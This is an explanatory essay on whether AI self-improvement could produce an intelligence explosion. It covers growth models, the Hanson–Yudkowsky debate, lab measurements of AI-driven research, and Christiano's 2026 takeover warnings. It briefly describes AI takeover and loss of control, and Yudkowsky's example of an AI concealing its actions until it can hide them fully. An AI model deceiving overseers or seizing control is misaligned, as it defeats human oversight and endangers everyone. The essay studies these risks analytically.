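Speeding up a slow computer program usually gets harder as the work goes on. On the first afternoon, a programmer might notice that the program repeats one calculation a thousand times, fix it, and make the program ten times faster. A month later, the same programmer is pleased with a 5% gain. A cleverer programmer would speed it up more at that stage, but would still be limited to the inefficiencies that remained.

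Hanson's objection that the problems get harder doesn't rule out an explosion, because the AI solving them also gets better.

### One equation, three outcomes

Sandberg's review of growth models includes an equation that combines both forces in one number. Without a constant that only sets the units, it is:

dx/dt = x^φ

Sandberg uses x for knowledge, but it can also stand for how good an AI system is at AI research. The left side is the speed at which x rises, and φ, the returns exponent, determines how that speed changes with x. If φ is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If φ is 0.5, it improves only 1.4 times as fast, because harder problems offset part of its advantage. If φ is 1.5, it improves 2.8 times as fast.

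Suppose x starts at 1:

| φ | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | Each takes longer than the last |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | All take the same time |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | Each is quicker than the last, and x is infinite at time 2 |

In all three cases, there is a feedback loop and the AI does all of the research. Whether the loop explodes depends only on φ.

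The exponent doesn't determine how many years any of this takes. The unit of time is the time x would take to rise from 1 to 2 at its starting speed. If that is ten years, the explosive loop takes eighteen years to reach 100. If it is a week, the loop with φ = 0.5 gets there in about four months, which can be much too fast for comfort even though its percentage growth rate is falling.

When φ is between 0 and 1, x eventually passes every level, though each doubling takes longer than the one before. This differs from Yudkowsky's chain reaction, where a k below 1 gives a fixed total number of improvements.

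The value of φ has to be estimated from evidence about research. Some growth economists have argued that only φ = 1 is plausible, because a higher value implies infinite knowledge at some future date and a lower one implies that knowledge started from zero at some past date. But a growth curve can fit for a time without holding forever, as von Foerster's did, so these implications don't rule out other values.

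### Chalmers and proportional gains

Chalmers's 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, fills in the premise that Good left out. Its argument has three steps, all of which assume that nothing gets in the way:

1. There will be AI at about the human level.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow.
3. If there is AI of that kind, AI that is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow.

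The third step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring at least proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine that is 10% more intelligent is a 10% better designer, and can therefore build a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After thirty generations, intelligence is about seventeen times its starting level. If every generation takes the same amount of time, this is the case where φ = 1.

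Either half of the supposition could fail. More intelligence might not make a machine a proportionally better designer. Even if it did, a 10% better designer might find only a 5% improvement, because the remaining improvements were harder to find. Chalmers listed diminishing returns as a possible obstacle but thought they were unlikely to be a serious one, because small differences in design ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

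Turing's work is good evidence that intelligence can produce enormous gains. But he took one step, at a time when almost nobody had tried to design a computer, and Chalmers's argument requires the gains to continue over a long series of steps.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the series of improvements would peter out. An intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to continue across many orders of magnitude, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence.

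His main evidence against it is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose about eighteenfold. He adds that chips are approaching physical limits, and that progress usually depends on several things at once, so improving one soon leaves another as the bottleneck. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear growth in playing strength.

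The record for chips shows that ideas were getting much harder to find, but also that the returns to research were high enough for an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over the period, while research increased eighteenfold, which is a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If computers had been doing the research, and twice the computing power had meant twice the research, each round of improvement would have been larger than the last.

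That isn't quite a refutation, because the research effort of those years came with new laboratories and equipment, and thinking alone would have achieved less. But it does show that ideas getting harder to find would prevent an explosion only if the difficulty grew faster than the ability to deal with it.

The chess example has a different weakness, which is that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. A 2018-era argument from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, also starts from chess and calls it "very plausible" that machine design has similar diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. But chess ratings are already logarithmic, as Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. On the usual scale,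 a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A chess program that gains 50 points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Neither scale is the true one. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so "diminishing returns" may reflect the choice of scale as much as the machine's actual progress. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on a scale in this way, so it is harder to answer.

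### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment. Someone uses computing power or better algorithms to do some thinking, then uses that thinking to produce bigger, faster or better-designed minds. The return is how much more thinking those minds can do than it took to produce them. To make the disagreement more precise, he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would prove it wrong.

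This is an improvement on his 2008 posts, which relied on intuition about how such systems behave. It also lets sceptics and believers put their disagreement in numbers.

Economists who study AI research now have such a curve, adapted from the growth models of Charles Jones. In Ord's notation, A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because, when the number of researchers doubles, they get in each other's way and duplicate some of the work. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

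This example uses made-up values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. If a fixed number of people do the research, L is constant and φ is 1 − β, or 0.5. That is the slow loop in the table, which needs 18 units of time to reach 100. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips instead, L grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Ideas are just as hard to find as before, but the growing workforce raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β, or 1.1, and the loop reaches 100 in 3.7 units.

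Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that recent software progress had probably been faster than the growth in research effort behind it. The loop accelerates if each doubling of research brings more than one doubling in efficiency, which in the model means that λ/β is above 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's central estimate of λ/β is 1.2, which happens to be what the made-up values give.

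But their range is 0.4 to 3.6. With λ still at 0.6, the low end gives φ = 0.1, and the software takes 69 units of time to become a hundred times more efficient. The high end gives φ = 1.4, and it takes 2 units. The data are compatible with both a loop that soon slows down and one that explodes almost at once.

Ord also notes that this model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, so it isn't strictly a model of an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could end up with a billion copies of a competent researcher but no researcher who is more capable. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, since the copies could also work on making better minds.

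A billion researchers would also need chips, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models. In the past, the number of researchers and the number of chips grew together. If only the number of researchers grows, most of them will have to wait to run their experiments. This shortage is the most concrete form of Thorstad's bottleneck. An AI might need fewer experiments because it chose them better, but nobody knows how many fewer.

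*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post, uses an earlier model of Davidson's in which the software loop can either converge or diverge, but predicts smaller returns from self-improvement than he does. The post describes the two views as mostly compatible, because they differ on the size of the returns, not on whether the loop exists.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

If software alone is not enough, AI could also improve the chips it runs on and build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as three loops. The estimates below assume that AI has fully taken over the work, and are, in its own words, very rough:

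| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can accelerate by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | A hundred thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

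The last column is in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. The percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Chip production is the slowest loop, but it is the most likely to accelerate because it includes all the robots and mines that a chip factory needs, and twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output, as long as raw materials last. Any improvement in the robots' design then takes the returns above the threshold.

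The loops can also reinforce each other. Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together 90%. A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, shows how. In it, technology improves in proportion to its own level and to the number of people, and better technology feeds more people. With a fixed population, technology would grow exponentially. Once the population can grow too, it follows the equation above with φ = 2, so two processes that would not explode alone can explode together.

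So a weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion, but it would make a slow one more likely, since the explosion would have to wait for factories.

### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain helped immediately. In practice, a laboratory trains a model, puts it to work, and trains the next one some months later. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and finds that it matters more than the size of the gains.

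He illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI now runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. By the end of the fourth year, the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

Now suppose that nobody can design, make and install a new generation of chips in less than six months, however fast they think. The first three doublings happen on schedule. After that, speed doubles every six months, which is very rapid but ordinary exponential growth. The computers are 16 times faster than at the start by the end of the fourth year, and about 65,000 times faster after ten years.

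Ord proves more generally that if each round adds a finite amount and no round can be shorter than some minimum, growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however fast the gains grow. But if the rounds get shorter fast enough, even small and dwindling gains are enough to reach infinity in a finite time, as long as their sum grows without limit.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month. Its ability eventually exceeds every exponential curve but is still finite on every date. The equation with φ can't represent this kind of growth, because in that model growth rates that keep rising mean φ is above 1 and ability becomes infinite by a finite date. Ord thinks this intermediate kind of growth is the normal case once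 the rounds have a minimum length.

He expects any explosion to go through several phases. While AI is replacing people, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady rate. Finally, it levels off at a limit that might be set by the laws of physics or by something much more mundane, such as the kind of neural network in use or a lack of training data in some field.

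AI could still speed up progress enough to warrant concern. If it made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year. The result matters more to anyone who thinks an explosion has to end in something like omniscience, because an explosion could stop far short of that.

### How much of the research does AI do?

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own use of AI in research. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Naam describes an Anthropic chart in which the company's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of research tasks but complete none entirely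 by themselves.

The 26% is uncertain, because Anthropic's models were in effect marking their own work. As a share of the work, it also doesn't show which parts mattered most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These were all research tasks, and the success rate varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

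The trend is hard to interpret because staff choose which tasks to hand over to the agents. The figures understate the real progress if staff handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if staff learned to hand over only the tasks the agents were good at.

Naam finds OpenAI's earlier data discouraging. Over the first seven months of 2026, its models completed only 86% of tasks unaided among those that would take a person less than fifteen minutes. *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, had predicted that by July AI systems would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about eleven hours. Naam admits that the tasks differ, but AI research seems much harder for AI than the coding tests that people usually extrapolate from.

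Counting code is no better, because the same increase in code can imply quite different gains in research. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase could mean. One possibility is that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, but extra code was of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spent the saved time on other things. Another is that AI had made coding only moderately faster, but extra code was so valuable that researchers wrote much more of it.

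### How much faster is the research going?

From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure the progress itself by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The report's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and it covered models that Anthropic had not released. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

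METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute any faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the newest model let them work up to twelve times faster, but METR gave this very little weight because people answered without much thought and a speedup in one person's work is not the same as a speedup of the whole company.

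This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has obvious gaps. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve most. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also said that the speed-up was hard to quantify.

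METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power for experiments. That counts against the worry about researchers queuing for chips, at least for now. But METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its latest view.

The report led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts dramatically, Mowshowitz reports. The Project's two milestones are a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, and an AI that outperforms top experts and could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz is more cautious than the Project and thinks the first is a little less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He expects the second to follow quickly, because the first would build it. The returns matter for that last step. A doubling of the present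 pace is a good reason to expect the first milestone sooner, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the second will take after that.

Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the evidence available in September. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If "strength" is something like Yudkowsky's k, then k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and one improvement would lead to at most 1.25 improvements in total, including the first. Davidson and Houlden's range for software is much higher, starting at 0.4, although the two calculations may not measure quite the same thing. Naam wrote before METR's report, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

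### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen interviews included doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. The researchers mentioned computing power as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five.

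Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants. This agrees quite well with what Anthropic later said about Claude's judgement.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have investors to impress and attract employees who already believe. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, so it is hard to know which group to trust. The sample, drawn from 182 people who were invited, was also small and not random. The interviews are more than a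 year old, which is a long time in this field.

### Why the share doesn't reveal φ

We could know AI's exact share of the research and still not know φ. In the table at the start of this section, AI does 100% of the work in every case, yet one loop explodes while another becomes very slow.

The share isn't a good guide to speed either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, with all the time spent on the 10% that people still did. These gains come from replacing people and could happen only once. Forethought makes the same point about the loops, which would bring a speed-up when AI took over but might then slow down again if the returns were too weak.

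METR's figure comes closer because it measures speed, but Anthropic was still handing work over to AI during the period METR measured, and that alone could explain a doubling of the pace. Estimating φ would require separating the effect of using more AI from the effect of using better AI, then adjusting for any change in the number of chips and people.

The measurements would also have to be much more precise. In the three loops in the table, x starts rising at the same speed, and by the time it has grown by 10%, the speeds are 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15. METR's confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to detect differences that small. The loops become easy to tell apart only late in the process, when x has grown tenfold and the explosive loop is running ten times as fast as the slow one.

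Ord adds a more basic problem. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole curve of returns, and a laboratory can measure only the part it has already covered. Returns may fall later even if they look explosive now, or pick up from a weak level when AI learns to do something new. Ord still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how the returns are changing and how short a generation can get. He therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long each round of training takes.

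## Would rapid improvement have to be sudden and confined to one project?

If AI keeps getting better at improving AI, faster and faster, that would be an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't have to be FOOM, because the acceleration might take thirty years and involve a thousand companies.

One project could also get far ahead of everyone else slowly. Suppose a company that produces a thousandth of the world's output grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. After about thirty years, it would produce as much as the rest of the world combined.

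Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether rapid improvement would be sudden and confined to one project in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Hanson lists their points of agreement, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

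### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan from a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. The company plans to spend millions improving them, keep the main improvements to itself, and stop only when its costs are low enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

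The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, but he never suggested that his team might take over the world. The tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

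Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to pull ahead in this way if a small team of people could not.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a head start in the right field is not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because better software did not improve the brains of the people using it. Yudkowsky similarly thought that the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output improved the competitor itself, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

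### What lets a leader pull away

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens if earlier wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors can copy each other, share technical standards or need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not get nearly so far ahead. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

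Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own, such as differences in design, which could make shared standards less useful. So they largely agreed about competition, but not about whether AI would be more like early life or industry.

Yudkowsky thought early life showed that a better way of searching for improvements beats a larger supply of material. He imagined replacing the tons of primitive life on the early Earth with a few dozen cells from the future. The total mass of life would shrink, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the new cells would make up the lost mass in a handful of doublings. In the same way, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources might overtake everyone else if it was much better at finding improvements. This answers the objection that one project is too small, but it doesn't explain how the project would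 become so much better than its rivals, which was Hanson's main doubt.

### Growth curves and faster engineers

The two men also looked for different kinds of evidence. Hanson looked at growth rates over a very long period and saw steady growth interrupted by perhaps four jumps to a faster rate. These came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another jump was likely within a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterward the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson put the chance that the pattern would not hold at between a quarter and a half.

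Yudkowsky admitted that he had never thought to check his theory against growth curves. He thought a trend could be trusted only as long as its causes stayed the same. Moore's law, for example, came from engineers who thought at the speed of human neurons. If engineers thought a million times faster, chips ought to improve faster, and he would be "downright indignant" if they didn't. He wouldn't say how much faster, because he thought the best anyone could do with something so new was to picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favored one side.

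He was probably right about the engineers, but the argument supports only half of his scenario. If every company can employ engineers who think a million times faster, every company speeds up. The argument gives no reason to expect one of them to get far ahead.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, without settling it.

### The blacksmith in the city square

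Hanson took up the question again in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that the book assumed a local explosion with hardly any argument for it. He accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, and that this could speed up the whole economy. But he couldn't see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over the world within weeks of a time when a single person with ordinary tools could usually beat it.

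In his view, intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and a system that performs well across a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good parts. To get far ahead of everyone else, a project would have to improve those parts faster than the rest of the world, which is also trying to improve them. A feedback loop doesn't give the project a lead if it works nearly as well outside the project. Secrecy would stop others from copying the improvements, but the project would also give up the money it could earn by selling them.

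Hanson compared the scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine on hearing that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, then waves it in a city square and commands everyone to bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places.

This argument's weakest claim is that there is no one place to improve intelligence. Hanson had been an AI researcher for nine years, ending in the 1990s, and had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. Since then, companies have made much of their progress with one general method, training very large neural networks, which improves translation, programming and many other skills together. The method still depends on many small engineering improvements, as Hanson would expect. Any rival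 with enough chips and data can also use it, so his argument against a local explosion holds up better than his account of intelligence.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson expected the next jump in growth to come from emulations (another name for uploads), which could do the jobs of the people they were copied from. In 2008 he guessed that emulations were two to six decades away and would arrive before hand-coded AI.

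Factories can build machines much faster than families can raise workers, so the supply of people limits how fast an economy can grow. Emulations would remove that limit, because the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run copies of skilled workers. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

No mind in this economy has to be smarter than the person it came from. Growth is extremely fast because there are so many workers, and they are spread across competing firms that trade with one another. So Hanson, the best-known opponent of FOOM, forecast changes that most people would call sudden. He also allowed that emulations might arrive abruptly, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

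In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that emulations now look less likely to come first, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But the same economics would apply to any worker that a company can copy, including an AI system that could do a person's whole job.

### More's Surge

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the philosopher Max More predicted slower change: "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once or, if it did, that it would transform the world within weeks.

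He had the first doubt because humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make people much smarter. A machine that thought like a person but faster would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for the results of its experiments. His second doubt concerned the world outside the machine, where a superintelligence would need money and would have to work with people and organizations that moved at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganize how they worked.

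Max More thought that one superintelligence, or even a few, would not speed up the world very much. He thought millions of fast human-level minds working together could bring impressively swift progress, though he still didn't expect a sharp break. If those minds are software, creating millions of them mostly requires enough computers, so this part of his argument is less reassuring than it might seem.

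In the same discussion, Sandberg considered how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. More knowledge requires more specialists, and he guessed that the smallest such group would be between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. AI that could learn any specialty would greatly reduce the number of people needed, but the group would still depend on others for chips and electricity.

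The constraints More describes slow AI research less than they slow changes in factories, laws and habits, because much of the research takes place inside computers. An economy could therefore go through something like his Surge while a few laboratories progressed much faster. Institutions might slow the laboratories too. Mowshowitz thought in November 2026 that companies or governments might still agree to limit the pace, or even pause.

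### Vinge's favourite

More was replying to Vinge, who did expect a sudden takeoff but not necessarily in one machine. In September 1998, after warning that betting was foolish, Vinge listed the possibilities from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution".
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Amplified human intelligence, tied with Metaman, the gradual merging of people and machines.

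Fine-grained distribution means a very large number of small connected devices instead of one big computer. So the future Vinge thought most likely was as sudden as FOOM but spread across a network.

Knowing that a system is widely distributed doesn't quite settle who would control it. A criminal who takes over a million home computers, for example, controls all of them. The system in Vinge's scenario could belong to everyone, to a single company or to nobody, and he doesn't specify which in his list.

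### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Christiano took over from Hanson as the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, though even his "slow" takeoff would alarm most people. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. According to Alexander, output now takes about 25 years to double, so even in the first stage of a slow takeoff, growth would be roughly six times as fast as it is today.

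Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is easier to make and almost as useful. If many companies are competing to find such opportunities, one of them will build it, and the weaker AI will already be changing the world when the stronger one arrives. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up gradually.

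Gradual improvement could still be very fast. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps doubling it again after six months, and again three months after that. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Davidson's model, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and became significantly superhuman within another year.

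Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but they haven't built even a small part of a space program. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so easy improvements went unused for a long time. Companies look for such improvements deliberately. Alexander illustrates the argument with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had overlooked something obvious for years.

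That is a good answer when companies know what they are looking for. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can bring a very wide range of new abilities. If AI researchers find a change like that by accident, their hard work looking for other improvements won't make the result gradual.

Yudkowsky argued that steady gains in ability can have sudden effects. In Alexander's example, an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Yudkowsky's own example was deception. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting.

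Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views are very hard to tell apart in advance. Yudkowsky thinks regulation will keep early AI from adding much to economic output, and that dangerous AI won't wait for anyone's approval. As Alexander puts it, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, "and these worlds look the same until you are dead." The two eventually bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Alexander admits he didn't work out how the bet bore on their argument.

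Alexander judged the debate by how it changed other people's opinions. After the debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction about output a 69% chance of being right, about 4% lower than before. In a simple survey, the median answer moved from halfway between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views to somewhat nearer Yudkowsky's. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

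### Leaps that people make

By 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought that dangerous leaps required an AI to rewrite itself. He said that events from 2015 to 2020 had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than his own forecasts had, which he counted as his mistake. Two of his examples were AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither program designed its own successor; engineers at DeepMind combined several methods to build each one, and the results surprised much of the field.

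A team of people might be the first to get all the parts of a general intelligence working together, and then run the system on a hundred times as many processors. That alone might make the system dangerous. It might go on to improve itself, but by then people could already have lost control of it.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects some future kind of AI, quite different from today's language models, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with zero to thirty person-years of research. A team of ten could do thirty person-years of work in three years. He thinks the takeoff would be extremely sharp and local, even without recursive self-improvement. In *AI 2027*, by comparison, people and AI do millions of person-years of research to make the same advance.

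Byrnes calls his belief unusual, and it is hard to test because nobody has built the kind of AI he describes. But if he is right, evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak would do little to rule out one project suddenly taking the lead.

### What has happened so far

The most capable AI of 2026 comes from several companies that train similar kinds of models at enormous expense. It is neither an emulation nor a small, hand-written program designed to improve itself. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If either company had gone FOOM, he probably would not be choosing between their models based on which was more useful.

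Rivals also depend on each other, as Hanson expected. In May 2026 Anthropic arranged to use computing power at Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor SpaceX. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026) discusses the arrangement under the heading "Anthropic Eats Elon's Compute". Some companies let anyone download their models. One such model is the Chinese GLM-5.3, and *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (Shapira) links to an Anthropic article about it and the spread of advanced hacking abilities.

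Other facts fit Yudkowsky's view better. The same list of links includes a report that Google restricted access to a new Gemini model over safety concerns. A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one. General training methods have also produced broad jumps in ability, whereas Hanson expected the slow accumulation of separate parts.

Today's close race between AI companies is weaker evidence against a local takeoff than it seems. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's AI is 19% better. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader's AI about 8,000 times better. So faster progress would turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one, unless rivals also became much quicker at copying.

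### Christiano's warnings

In November 2026 Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave three public lectures in Toronto. Christiano (2026) said in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast as they could. He hoped for much better odds because he didn't expect people to build it that fast, and he stressed that any such number was a subjective opinion.

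He had become more worried over the autumn. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Over two months, he also raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

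BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's view that AI had brought more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. He thought machine-learning research could advance similarly, although it is messier and needs more computing power for experiments.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano in November 2026 and summed up his view as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano still argues that AI will take over AI research gradually.

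However, the new timing leaves little time for world output to double over four years before it doubles in one, as his 2018 definition of a slow takeoff requires. If growth stayed at a few percent a year until superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, and output then doubled during 2028, there would have been no earlier four-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast by that definition.

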